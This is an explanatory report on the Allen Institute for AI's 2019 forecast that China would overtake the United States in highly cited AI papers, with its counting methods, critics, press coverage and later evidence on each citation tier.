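# The Allen Institute's 2019 forecast that China would overtake the United States in AI research, and its critics

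## What did the Allen Institute forecast in 2019?

On March 13, 2019, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, published a forecast that China would soon overtake the United States in highly cited research on artificial intelligence (AI). A citation is a mention of one paper in the reference list of another, and people who study science often count citations as a sign of influence. If current trends continued, wrote Field Cady and Oren Etzioni in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, China would pass the United States in:

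- the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019
- the most-cited 10% in 2020
- the most-cited 1% by 2025

Etzioni, a computer scientist, launched AI2 with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in January 2014, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. He was its chief executive until late 2022 and is now professor emeritus at the University of Washington. Cady was the institute's data scientist. His job was to build tools that use machine learning to mine scientific literature, according to his author's note for *The Data Science Handbook*.

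The two men offered their analysis as a response to a plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three steps. By 2020 Chinese AI should match the most advanced in the world, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 China should achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies. By 2030 it should be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents, but conceded that the country lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things.

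Analysts cannot directly observe a country's strength in research, so they count the papers its researchers publish. Papers are public and dated, and they list their authors' institutions. Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, noted that analysts apply citation measures to single publications, but more often to researchers, institutions, journals or whole countries. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, looked at the AI comparisons of this period, including AI2's, in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*. They observed that such studies generally treat the number and impact of papers as a proxy for a research community's productivity.

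These counts assign a paper to a country based on the universities, companies or other institutions its authors list on it, regardless of the authors' nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen at an American university, for example, counts as American.

### From papers to a forecast

Cady and Etzioni took their data from the February 21, 2019 version of the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, authors and citations that Microsoft Research maintained. They counted any journal or conference paper that the database labeled "artificial intelligence" as an AI paper, which gave them more than two million papers up to the end of 2018. They used the database's estimated citation counts, and reported very similar results when they used only the citations it had on record.

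They then used rules of thumb to sort the papers by country. An institution was classed as American if its website ended in .com or .edu. It was classed as Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven further words, most of them Chinese cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan. These rules misclassify some institutions, as the authors acknowledged. Alibaba, a Chinese company, counted as American because its website ends in .com. A paper was American if at least one author had an American affiliation, and Chinese if at least one had a Chinese affiliation or the text was in Simplified Chinese. A paper with authors in both countries therefore counted in full for each, a practice called whole counting. Only 5.5% of the American papers and 5.6% of the Chinese papers counted for both countries.

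Cady and Etzioni next ranked each year's AI papers by citations. A single ranking across all years would have favoured older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. A top-10% paper of 2018 is one of the 10% most cited AI papers published that year, and the top 50% and top 1% are defined the same way. Cady and Etzioni then calculated each country's share of each tier, year by year.

To make the forecast, the institute fitted a straight line to each country's share over the last five years of data and extended the two lines until they crossed. If the American share is a + bt and the Chinese share is c + dt, where t is the number of years after 2018, the lines cross at t = (a − c)/(d − b), which is the gap in 2018 divided by the yearly rate at which it closes. The lines crossed in early 2020 for the top 10% and in 2025 for the top 1%. The calculation doesn't include budgets, talent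 or policy, so the forecast depends heavily on the condition "if current trends continue".

### The figures

Cady and Etzioni counted just under 5,000 AI papers worldwide in 1985 and over 143,000 in 2018. China passed the United States in the yearly number of papers in 2006, during a surge that began around 2001 and peaked in 2010, well before the government's plan. GeekWire pointed out that China's output went up and down after that but never fell below the American total.

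Cady and Etzioni's date of 2006 for China taking first place in AI papers depends on the database. Ish and colleagues searched Scopus, a commercial index of research abstracts, for 64 AI-related terms and found that China drew level with the United States in mid-2008, then slowed to roughly the American pace of growth. Their search missed papers that were not in English, whereas Cady and Etzioni credited China with every paper written in Simplified Chinese. The State Council still ranked China second in 2017. China is among the two largest producers of AI papers in all three counts.

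In 2018 the United States still led China in highly cited papers. The American share of the top 10% had declined slowly from a peak of 47% in 1982 to a low of 29%, while China's had risen steeply to a high of 26.5%. The top 10% of that year's 143,000 papers was about 14,300, so the American lead of 2.5 percentage points was roughly 360 papers. If the fitted lines were close to these 2018 figures, the projected crossing in early 2020 implies that the gap was closing by a little over one percentage point a year. For the top 1%, about 1,430 papers, the projected crossing was five years later.

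The Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most citations of any Chinese institution, and Tsinghua University had the second most. The Chinese University of Hong Kong came third and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology fourth, since the analysis counted Hong Kong as part of China.

### Why citations, and why the result might be too low

By 2019 it was well known that China published more AI papers than the United States, and a common response was that much of the Chinese work was minor. Cady and Etzioni mentioned this stereotype of "incremental research contributions" and chose their measure to test it. To enter the top 10%, a paper has to be cited more than nine in ten of its contemporaries, which excludes the unread papers that can inflate a total count.

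Cady and Etzioni also thought their measure was better than an average. The *AI Index 2018*, an annual report from Stanford University, had already found that researchers were citing Chinese papers at an increasing rate. But they objected that a country's average rises if it publishes more middling papers or fewer poor ones, and neither change would bring it closer to the front of the field. A report from Tsinghua University used a method more like theirs, looking at highly cited papers. However, it considered only the top 1% and measured AI papers against all of computer science, so shifts elsewhere in computer science could affect its results. The AI2 analysis also had more recent data than either report, since the *AI Index* had citations only up to 2016 and the Tsinghua report stopped at 2017.

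The authors called citation counts a "lagging indicator" and suggested that their results might therefore understate China's rising impact. Etzioni told GeekWire that the lag arises because, after a paper comes out, other researchers have to read it and then write and publish papers that cite it. A count taken in early 2019 thus reflects what people were reading some time before. The delay affects American papers too, so it hides Chinese progress only to the extent that China was gaining. It also means that the papers from 2018, the last point on each line, had had very little time to gather citations.

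Cady and Etzioni acknowledged other weaknesses. They called raw citation counts a noisy measure and planned to repeat the study using Semantic Scholar's "Highly Influential Citations" instead. They also planned to examine whether authors prefer to cite people of their own nationality, and they granted that the United States remained "firmly ahead" in best-paper awards.

### What Etzioni drew from it

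Etzioni used the forecast to argue for a change in American policy. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, and within days Etzioni published an opinion piece in *Wired*, "What Trump's Executive Order on AI is Missing". In March he made two demands in nearly every interview. He told MIT Technology Review that the country needed "to urgently increase AI research funding, and commit to visas" for students and experts in AI. He told GeekWire that the administration had to stop discouraging students and scholars from immigrating, and that the executive order and the new White House budget proposal lacked specifics on basic research. In an email to The Verge, he ranked immigration above funding.

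The argument about visas is consistent with how the papers were counted. Each paper was assigned to a country by affiliation, so a Chinese graduate's work adds to the American share if she stays in Seattle and to the Chinese share if she goes home to Beijing. But Cady and Etzioni had no data on migration. Their statement that American obstacles to foreign students and scholars were "likely to exacerbate the trend towards Chinese supremacy in AI research" was an opinion about the cause of future changes, which they could not test with publication shares and trend lines.

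The Trump administration did not accept that the United States was losing ground, according to two officials' replies reported in PYMNTS's *China Sneaks Up On US In AI Research Race*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, said that the American system was better at driving new technologies and that the government was prioritizing long-term research. Paul Dabbar, an undersecretary at the Department of Energy, pointed to the country's scientific institutions, government programs and technology companies.

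### How the press retold it

The analysis received wide coverage within two days, much of it less careful than the original. Its title has since changed. GeekWire gave it in March 2019 as "China to Overtake U.S. in AI Research", as did Changelog, a site for software developers, but the title on the page now has "May Overtake". Ish and colleagues cited the milder title and listed August 23, 2019 as their access date, which suggests that AI2 made the change within about five months. The web address in their reference still contains the older wording.

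Headlines listed on the Allen Institute for AI's *News Articles* page differed in how much they claimed. *The Wall Street Journal* ran "China Gains on U.S. in Highly Cited AI Research", which is accurate. *Wired* ran "China is Catching Up to the US in AI Research—Fast", and *The Verge* ran "China is about to overtake America in AI research". *MIT Technology Review* went furthest with "China may overtake the US with the best AI research in just two years". This headline changed "most-cited" to "best", and its "two years" matches none of the three forecasts exactly. The article under it was more cautious and quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought the change would take longer. The shift from citations to quality came partly from Cady and Etzioni, who had introduced the citation ranking as a way "to better assess the quality of the research". On his website, Cady sums up their article as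 being about "the most important research".

Reporters also misidentified the source of the data, which was the Microsoft Academic Graph. MIT Technology Review and GeekWire credited Semantic Scholar, AI2's academic search engine, although GeekWire mentioned Microsoft's database at the end of its article. The mistake is understandable because the post's opening lines name the Semantic Scholar project as the author of the analysis, and the Microsoft Academic Graph appears only further down. *Nature* identified the source correctly in an August report, which also said that the forecast depended on the trend continuing. Scientific American reprinted that report as *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*

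Other errors crept in as the story travelled:

- TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019) had all two million papers originating in China. It also read the result as largely confirming that China would match American expertise by 2020, though the Chinese plan's goals for that year covered industry and applications as well as research.
- An AFP report in The Star's *Researchers* (2019) had China overtaking the United States "in artificial intelligence" as a whole. It added that many of China's papers were considered "medium-quality" or "low-quality", words that Cady and Etzioni had used only in discussing how to interpret the *AI Index*.
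- In the *South China Morning Post*, Dai, in *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric*, turned each country's share of the top papers into its share of citations, which is a different quantity.

The forecast date for the top 1% also varied. The post gives 2025, Etzioni told GeekWire "within five years", and PYMNTS quotes him as telling *The Wall Street Journal* that it looked like 2022 or 2023.

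Policy writing stated the forecast even more firmly. The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a national security essay from Harvard University, cites AI2's "authoritative assessment" that China would overtake the United States in the top 50% of papers in 2019, "will take the lead" in the top 10% in 2020, and that the United States "will fall to second" in the top 1% by 2025. The essay adds that China remained behind in breakthrough papers, but omits the condition that current trends continue.

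## Could the method support the forecast?

In 2018 the United States led China by only about 360 top-10% papers, so modest errors in sorting or ranking papers could move the projected crossover by a year or more.

### Sorting institutions by web address

Counting .com and .edu addresses as American caused errors in both directions. It inflated the American total by including foreign companies that use .com, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent of China and Siemens of Germany. It also lowered the total by leaving out the many American research bodies that use .org or .gov, such as NASA and AI2 (allenai.org), so a paper written entirely at AI2 counted for neither country.

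Cady and Etzioni replied that .com affiliations were rare, appearing on under 2% of Chinese papers and 5.2% of American papers. The Chinese figure is little help, because an English paper written only by Alibaba staff never counted as Chinese and so cannot be among the 2%. The American figure does set an upper limit, since at most 5.2% of American papers could have counted as American only because of a .com address. If the same proportion held in the top 10% of 2018, those papers would account for 1.5 percentage points of the 29% American share, which was 2.5 points ahead of China's. The true error was probably much smaller, since Google, Microsoft and IBM also have .com addresses and are American.

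However, 5.2% looks low, since the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* put corporate-affiliated research at 19.2% of American AI publications. Cady and Etzioni's data go back decades, which may explain part of the difference, but the data may also be missing many company affiliations.

The Allen Institute noted in a footnote that Microsoft Research Asia was conspicuously absent from its list of top Chinese institutions, and suggested a defect in the data. The laboratory is in Beijing, where a small team created ResNet, an influential neural network. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that studied China's economy, called it perhaps the most important institution in the growth of Chinese AI. The rule for assigning institutions to countries may be as much to blame as the data. The laboratory's name contains none of the words that marked an institution as Chinese, and if the database listed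 it under microsoft.com, it counted as American.

Assigning multinational laboratories to the country of their headquarters may be reasonable, and MacroPolo did so deliberately in a May 2019 study of AI researchers. But the web-address rule also classified Alibaba as American, so it followed neither headquarters nor location consistently.

In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (2020), Murdick, Dunham and Melot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead used the recorded locations of institutions. Their method gave different country affiliations from AI2's for 10% of the articles, but they did not report which country gained.

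Missing affiliations are another problem. Hung (2025) notes in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that OpenAlex, the open database that succeeded the Microsoft Academic Graph, has affiliations for only about 51% of its AI papers. Cady and Etzioni did not give the equivalent figure for their data. Their rules assigned a paper with no affiliation to China if it was in Simplified Chinese, but to no country if it was in English.

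### Dividing credit for joint papers

Fractional counting, the main alternative to whole counting, divides the credit for a joint paper. Some analysts divide it equally between countries, and others, including Hung, divide it according to the authors' affiliations. Murdick and colleagues gave neither country credit for a paper with authors in both. For a paper with three authors in the United States and one in China, the results are:

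| Counting rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, used by Cady and Etzioni | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by country | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fractional counting by author, used by Hung | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No credit for joint papers, used by Murdick and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

Whole counting adds one to both countries' totals for each US–Chinese paper, so these papers cannot by themselves create a lead. Papers with authors in third countries matter more. An American–British paper counts fully for the United States under whole counting but only partly under fractional counting, so the more a country collaborates, the more its total falls under fractional counting. Across all sciences, switching to fractional counting reduced the number of American papers by 16% and Chinese papers by 12%, according to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate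 counting method* (2015). *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications* (Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff, 2022) also reports a larger reduction for the United States.

If the same reductions of 16% and 12% applied to the top 10% of AI papers in 2018, the American share would fall from 29% to about 24.4% and the Chinese share from 26.5% to about 23.3%. The American lead would shrink from 2.5 points to about one. AI may not follow the pattern of science as a whole, but this rough calculation suggests that fractional counting would have put the crossing earlier than whole counting did.

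Cady and Etzioni reported that about 5.5% of each country's AI papers, counting both cited and uncited ones, were US–Chinese collaborations. CSET found that among the 5% most cited AI papers of 2019, such collaborations made up 24% of each country's total. How an analyst divides credit for joint work therefore matters much more among the most cited papers than one would expect from the 5.5% figure.

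### What counts as an AI paper

Cady and Etzioni relied on the Microsoft Academic Graph's "artificial intelligence" label to identify AI papers. Murdick and colleagues instead trained a language model on papers from the preprint repository arXiv, where authors label their work by subject and moderators check the labels. They used the model to pick out AI papers from more than 35 million articles. The two definitions overlapped by only 29%.

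With their definition and methods, China passed the United States in the top 1% of AI papers in 2018, whereas Cady and Etzioni had projected 2025. Both teams had data for 2018, and Cady and Etzioni still had the United States ahead that year, so the teams disagreed about which country was already leading as well as about the forecast.

The definition of AI may not explain the whole seven-year difference. Murdick and colleagues suggested that the rules for assigning papers to countries and the treatment of ties also contributed. Many papers have the same number of citations, so a cutoff at exactly 1% can split a group of tied papers. Murdick and colleagues included every tied paper, whereas Cady and Etzioni did not say how they handled ties. The CSET team also combined three databases, used the highest citation count for each paper and excluded papers that were not in English. Because so many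 choices changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed.

Their results for individual fields within AI are easier to interpret, because the method stayed the same. China passed the United States in the top 1% of computer vision papers in 2017 and of robotics papers in 2019, but had not done so in natural language processing by 2019, when the data ended. A definition of AI that includes more computer vision will therefore tend to give an earlier crossing. Changing only the database moved the crossings by one to three years.

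### Papers only months old

The data are dated February 21, 2019. By then, a paper from the first days of 2018 had been out for almost 14 months, and one from the last days of December for about seven weeks. Ranking papers within each year does not remove the advantage a January paper has over a December one.

It also cannot separate papers that have hardly any citations yet. If more than half of a year's papers have no citations, the boundary of the top 50% falls among tied papers. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) found that some ranking methods put too few papers in the top tiers, especially the top 50%, in the first years after publication. Ties can also make a tier too large. More than 10% of papers may reach the "top 10%" in the first two years, according to *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited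 references windows* (2025).

Early citations also come disproportionately from a paper's own authors, who already know about it. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that self-citations averaged 56% for papers first cited within six months of publication and 42% for those first cited in the following six months. An early ranking therefore favours research groups that quickly publish follow-up work.

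It takes years of citations to establish which papers belong in the top tiers. Rons (2013), in *Groups of Highly Cited Publications*, followed physics and mathematics articles from 2004 and checked how many highly cited papers stayed in that group when she added another year of citations. The overlap reached 80% after three to four years in physics, where citations come quickly, and after five or more in mathematics. The US National Science Board, in a note reproduced by Wagner and colleagues, requires at least two years of citation data for a meaningful measure. By that standard, two of the five years behind the forecast, 2017 and 2018, were too recent.

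Still, early citations do help predict later ones. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) found that papers with at least 20 citations a year after publication averaged more citations in their fourth year than papers from any of the 50 venues it compared them with. A country's share is also more stable than the list of papers behind it, because papers that drop out of the top tier may be replaced by others from the same country. But an error that affects the two countries differently could distort the comparison. Thelwall (2017), in *Microsoft Academic Automatic Document Searches*, found that Microsoft's citation counts agreed closely with those in Scopus for articles from 2012, but with national biases. His test did not cover papers only a few months old.

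Cady and Etzioni used estimated citation counts, which add citations that probably exist but that the database has not found. *The coverage of Microsoft Academic* (2017) reported that Microsoft had not fully disclosed how it made these estimates. This is a smaller worry, because known citations alone gave similar results.

Citations lag for both countries' papers, so Etzioni's "lagging indicator" argument implies a larger Chinese share only if researchers took longer to notice Chinese papers than American ones. If Chinese researchers were quick to cite one another, the early figures would overstate China's share. Cady and Etzioni could have checked by comparing China's share of the top papers of 2013 after one year and after five, but they reported no such test. The argument does hold in a narrower sense, because papers describe research done months earlier and any count of them is somewhat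 out of date.

### Extending the lines

Cady and Etzioni did not publish the slopes of their lines, so the following figures are only an illustration that starts from the actual 2018 shares.

| Points by which the gap closes each year | Years to close 2.5 points | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 2020 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | mid-2020 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2023 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2028 |

The last year of data was the least reliable, and it strongly influenced the result. One point of the top 10% was only 143 papers, but in a straight line fitted to five yearly points by least squares, the usual method, an error of one point in the final year moves the end of the line by 0.6 points and its slope by 0.2 points a year. If the fitted gap was 2.5 points and closing by 1.25 points a year, China would draw level at the start of 2020. If the true gap in 2018 was one point wider than the data showed, the corrected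 line would have a gap of 3.1 points closing by 1.05 points a year, and China would draw level at the end of 2020.

The forecast for the top 1% was much more fragile, because it extended five years of data seven years into the future. If the gap closed 40% faster or slower than expected, China would catch up in the top 10% between mid-2019 and early 2021, but could catch up in the top 1% anytime from 2023 to late 2029. The method could reasonably support a claim that China would catch up in the top 10% within a few years, but not a date as precise as 2025 for the top 1%. The forecast included no margin of error for either.

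The choice of five years also mattered because China's progress had not been steady. By Hung's count, its share of all AI papers fell between 2009 and 2016.

Ish and colleagues at RAND documented an earlier trend that did not last. They fitted growth rates to yearly counts of papers up to 2018, starting in 1962 for the United States and 1981 for China. Their logarithmic slopes convert to Chinese growth of about 34% a year until China's output matched America's between 2008 and 2009, and about 7.5% a year afterwards. American output grew about 11% a year throughout. Anyone who extended both trends from the point where they met would have expected China to publish more than two and a half times as many papers as the United States five years later. At the slower rate, China would have published about 15% fewer than the United States.

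The break does not refute the AI2 forecast. Ish and colleagues had no data on citations, and a country can publish more highly cited papers without publishing many more papers overall. In Cady and Etzioni's data, China's share of the most-cited 10% of papers was still rising steeply in 2018, a decade after the slowdown.

The RAND figures are also incomplete because they leave out papers written in Chinese. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 Chinese papers in Scopus, while a search for the Chinese term in CNKI, a database of Chinese scholarship, found 10,733. CSET, which includes CNKI in its data, warns in *Counting AI Research* that counts without it may differ. Ish and colleagues also counted a paper more than once if it matched several search terms. They placed the break in their fit where the two countries drew level because the data seemed to bend there, so the fit does not show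 that catching up caused the slowdown. They raised the possibility that the number of journals willing to publish AI papers limited growth in both countries.

They also found that the two research communities influenced each other. Both turned towards neural networks around 1990, and until about 2010 China's mix of topics resembled that of earlier American research. Papers circulate easily between the two countries, and researchers often move between them. Cady and Etzioni's straight-line projections did not allow for either country responding to the other, although Etzioni was urging the United States to respond to China.

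## Did China overtake the United States in highly cited AI papers?

China has overtaken the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers, probably before early 2020, the forecast date. It has very likely done the same in the top 50%, although no study from outside AI2 measured that tier directly. The forecast for the top 1% is unsettled, because no outside data series matches AI2's measure and papers from 2025 are too recent to rank by citations.

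To match AI2's measure, a study has to rank each year's AI papers separately, count the same top percentage, and give every country on a paper full credit. CSET's notes list a follow-up published by AI2, *China is closing in on the US in AI research*, by Jiangjiang Yang and Oren Etzioni, dated May 11, 2021. The other later counts come from outside the institute.

### The top 50%

Whether a country leads in the top half depends on how many papers it publishes and how often they reach that half. The closest evidence for the forecast year is in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University. It used the Microsoft Academic Graph, as AI2 had, but treated journals and conferences separately. China had led in the number of journal papers since 2017 and took the lead in conference papers in 2019. The world shares for 2020 were:

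| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Citations of journal papers | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Citations of conference papers | 11.8% | 40.1% |

China published almost one and a half times as many journal papers as the United States. It would therefore have had more journal papers than the United States in the most-cited half if its papers reached that half at least 68% as often as American ones. The AI Index has no figures on how often they did.

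The United States was almost certainly still ahead of China in total AI citations in 2020. China led in journal citations for the first time, by 0.9 percentage points, but the United States led in conference citations by 28.3 points. For China to lead in the two combined, journal papers would have needed over 31 times as many citations as conference papers. Michael Sellitto, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), saw "a qualitative improvement" in China's journal figures but called the research picture "not entirely clear" because of the conference figures, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021).

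However, total citations are a poor guide to which country has more papers in the top half. A paper with 10,000 citations adds 10,000 to its country's total but counts as only one paper in the top half. The United States could lead in total citations because of a few famous papers even if China had more papers in the top half.

China has since moved ahead in total citations as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits Chinese papers with 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, European papers with 19.5% and American papers with 12.6%. These figures come from OpenAlex and cover only publications in English, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for 2020. The country of origin was also unknown for 39.3% of the AI papers published in 2024.

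Hung's study of OpenAlex data comes closer to ranking papers by tier. It used a measure from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that divides a paper's citations by its age and labels the top quarter of papers high-impact. In 2025 China had about 48% of these papers and the United States 13–14%. China's share of all papers was much lower, at about 38%, while the American share was slightly higher, at 15–16%.

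Hung calculated those percentages among eleven countries and the European Union, not the whole world, and counted France, Germany and Spain twice, once individually and once within the EU. His figures for China cover only the mainland, whereas AI2 included Hong Kong. Affiliations were available for only about half of all AI papers, but the United States would have to lead by about 35 points among the rest to close the gap.

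A bigger worry is that the citation counts Hung used may contain errors. He reports an average of about 38 citations per Chinese AI paper for 2025 and about 15 per American one, but papers published in 2025 could hardly have collected that many by early 2026, when he downloaded the data. Stanford's figures for 2024, also from OpenAlex, imply more citations per American paper than per Chinese one. The United States had 7.3% of papers and 12.6% of citations, while China had 17.8% and 20.6%.

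Even so, China publishes far more papers than the United States and has passed it in the most-cited 10%, so it very probably leads in the most-cited half too. None of these studies can confirm that it took the lead in 2019.

### The top 10%

CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* uses the measure closest to AI2's. It counts AI papers at or above the 90th percentile for citations and gives each country full credit for joint papers. The United States had the larger share from 2010 to 2015, and China passed it in 2016.

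This result conflicts with both AI2's forecast and its data, which still showed the United States ahead in 2018. CSET merged six sources, one of them in Chinese, and used its own classifier instead of Microsoft's label. If CSET is right, China overtook the United States about four years before the early 2020 date that AI2 forecast.

The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei and the scientific publisher Elsevier found that China overtook the United States later, in 2019, according to Nikkei Asia's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*. They searched journal and conference papers for about 800 AI-related keywords and counted those in the top 10% by citations. The United States led in 2012 with 629 papers to China's 425, but by 2021 China had 7,401, about 70% more than the United States.

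It is unclear which papers Nikkei and Elsevier ranked to find the top 10%. They counted about 25,000 AI papers in 2012 and 135,000 in 2021. If the top 10% were a tenth of those, the two countries' combined count would have equalled 42% of it in 2012 and 87% in 2021. Even allowing for some double counting, a jump that large suggests that they may have ranked AI papers against a wider field. But the same standard applied to both countries, so the comparison is still useful.

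CSET's figures support Nikkei Asia's estimate of China's lead. In 2021, US–Chinese collaborations made up 28% of the American papers in the top 10% and about 17% of the Chinese ones. Both percentages refer to the same set of joint papers, so China must have had about 1.65 times (28/17) as many top-10% papers as the United States. That lead of about 65% is close to Nikkei Asia's 70%, although the two studies used different databases and ways of finding AI papers.

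A third count uses OpenAlex data. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* covers articles in OpenAlex's AI subfield that the database places in the top 10% for their year, with full credit to each country. The chart shows China ahead and runs through 2022. It gives the database filters needed to reproduce the count and is mainly useful as a pointer to the data.

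The forecast was therefore right that China would be ahead by 2020, but its timing is harder to credit. In CSET's data, China was already leading when Cady and Etzioni wrote, so the change they predicted had already happened. The Nikkei study is a fairer test of their trend lines because, like their analysis, it showed the United States ahead in 2018. In that study, China caught up about a year sooner than they projected, which is within the error one would expect from five years of noisy data.

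China did not lead in every part of AI at first. CSET found that the United States still had more top-10% papers than China from 2018 to 2022 in machine learning and in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. For the same years, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries roughly level in language processing. ASPI used a different database, as well as keyword searches and fractional counting.

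In its 2026 update, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025, ASPI found that China had taken the lead in natural language processing, where the United States had been narrowly ahead. In machine learning, China now has more than three times as many top-10% papers as the next country. The newest papers covered have had little time to be cited, but a three-to-one lead is unlikely to depend on them.

### The top 1%

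No outside series matches AI2's measure for the most-cited 1% of papers. The closest is by Murdick and colleagues, who reported that China passed the United States in 2018 but left out joint work and non-English papers.

Other studies of the top 1% used different measures. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared each country's number of top-1% papers with the number expected from its total output. Suppose China published 40,000 papers, with 400 in the top 1%, and the United States published 20,000, with 300 in the top 1%. China would lead on AI2's measure because it had more top-1% papers. The United States would lead on the relative measure because it had 1.5 times its expected number, while China had exactly its expected number.

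Min and colleagues concluded that China published more AI papers than the United States but lagged on measures of quality, which also included papers in leading journals and conferences. China could still lead on AI2's measure, since a country that publishes many more papers can have more highly cited ones even if they make up a smaller share of its output. Wagner and colleagues used the same kind of relative measure for all the sciences together and found that China passed the United States in 2019, but they did not report AI separately.

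Shukla (2023), in *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others*, reported that the top 1% of AI research in 2022 included twice as many Chinese papers as American ones. This ratio is weak evidence because the article appeared on January 18, 2023, when the newest of those papers were less than three weeks old.

The tiers on either side of the top 1% give a better idea of when China might have taken the lead. CSET found that China's output of top 5% papers rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. Its count included preprints, which companies such as OpenAI often use to publish results.

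At the narrow end, Stanford HAI listed the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year and credited each country once for every paper with an author there:

| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, so the top 1% would contain almost 2,600, while the top 100 is about the top 0.04%. The United States led the top 100 in all four years, but its lead shrank from 31 papers to five.

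Counting Hong Kong as part of China, as AI2 did, could put China ahead of the United States in 2024. Stanford listed Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. Some of these probably also had mainland authors, so the combined Chinese total is between 41 and 56. If at least six had no mainland author, China led in 2024 by AI2's rule. In the three earlier years, the United States led even if every Hong Kong paper is added to China's total.

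China usually catches up later in more exclusive tiers, as AI2's three dates imply. If that pattern holds, China passed the United States in the top 1% after reaching parity in the top 5% in 2019, and before or around the time it catches up in the top 100. That would make 2025 a reasonable forecast, though perhaps a late one. But the two studies defined AI differently and used different databases, and Murdick and colleagues' date of 2018 falls outside this range. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that China already leads in the top 1%.

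Acceptance at leading conferences is another measure of top research, based on reviewers' decisions instead of citations. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 of these conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. The gap narrowed from 42 percentage points to 20. At that rate China would not catch up until about 2027, but this projection uses only two data points, an even weaker basis for a forecast than AI2's five.

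### Why papers from 2025 cannot yet be judged

As of early December 2026, papers published in 2025 have been out for about 11 to 23 months, so none meets the US National Science Board's minimum of two years of citations. Poleg waits three years, which would put the first usable figures for 2025 papers in 2028.

Figures for recent years may also change. Hung treated his 2025 figures as provisional because OpenAlex may not yet have indexed work from late in the year. The latest papers in Stanford HAI's 2026 report are from 2024, and the institute warned that even that year's top 100 could change as citations accumulate. The count of 41 Chinese papers in the 2024 list is therefore less certain than the count of 33 for 2021.

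Despite the delay, the forecast can be tested earlier. AI2 projected that China would pass the United States "by 2025", so a Chinese lead among papers from 2022 or 2023 would confirm the forecast. Papers from 2022 are now old enough to rank even under a three-year rule, but there is no published count of that year's top 1% that uses AI2's counting rules.

### Papers accumulated over three decades

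Yearly shares compare how many highly cited papers each country produces now. The United States can fall behind China in yearly share and still have more highly cited papers in total, because the total includes its older papers. In AI2's data, the United States had a larger share than China of the most-cited 10% of papers in every year from 1982 to 2018.

Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez (2024), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications*, counted journal articles from 1991 to 2022 that had at least 100 citations by the end of 2022. American institutions appeared on 1,066 of them (45%) and Chinese institutions on 376 (16%). The threshold favours older articles, since one published in 2021 had at most two years to reach it. China could therefore have led in recent years despite the American lead in the total.

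The sample also represents AI research poorly. The search included the abbreviation "AI", which can also stand for artificial insemination and avian influenza. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez tried to remove such cases, but evidently missed many. *Theriogenology*, a journal of animal reproduction, had 35 of the highly cited articles and the *Journal of Dairy Science* had 33, compared with 39 in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal with the most. The search also covered mainly journals, although many important AI papers appear at conferences. The 45% and 16% figures are therefore too unreliable to show how large the American lead in older AI research is.

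## Do highly cited papers show who leads in AI?

Citation counts don't record why researchers cite a paper or what anyone builds with its results. Critics therefore doubted that a lead in highly cited papers would mean China led in AI, even if that lead came when the institute predicted.

### Chinese researchers citing one another

If Chinese researchers cite each other more than the work deserves, too many of their papers will rank among the most cited. In an email that The Verge quoted, Etzioni granted that "citation statistics could be influenced by more Chinese scientists citing each other", but said that several Chinese papers had also won best-paper awards, which do not depend on citation counts.

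CSET later found that Chinese papers among the 5% most cited in AI received 35% of their citations from outside China. Their foreign citations had risen steadily, but top American papers still received more. CSET attributed this to closer ties between the United States and other leading producers of AI research.

A large country should receive many citations from itself even if researchers cite without regard to nationality. In that case, if China wrote 30% of the world's papers, about 30% of the citations to Chinese papers would come from China. Home bias is the excess over that level. Size alone cannot explain a home share of 65%, since even by Hung's high count, China wrote only about 38% of AI papers in 2025.

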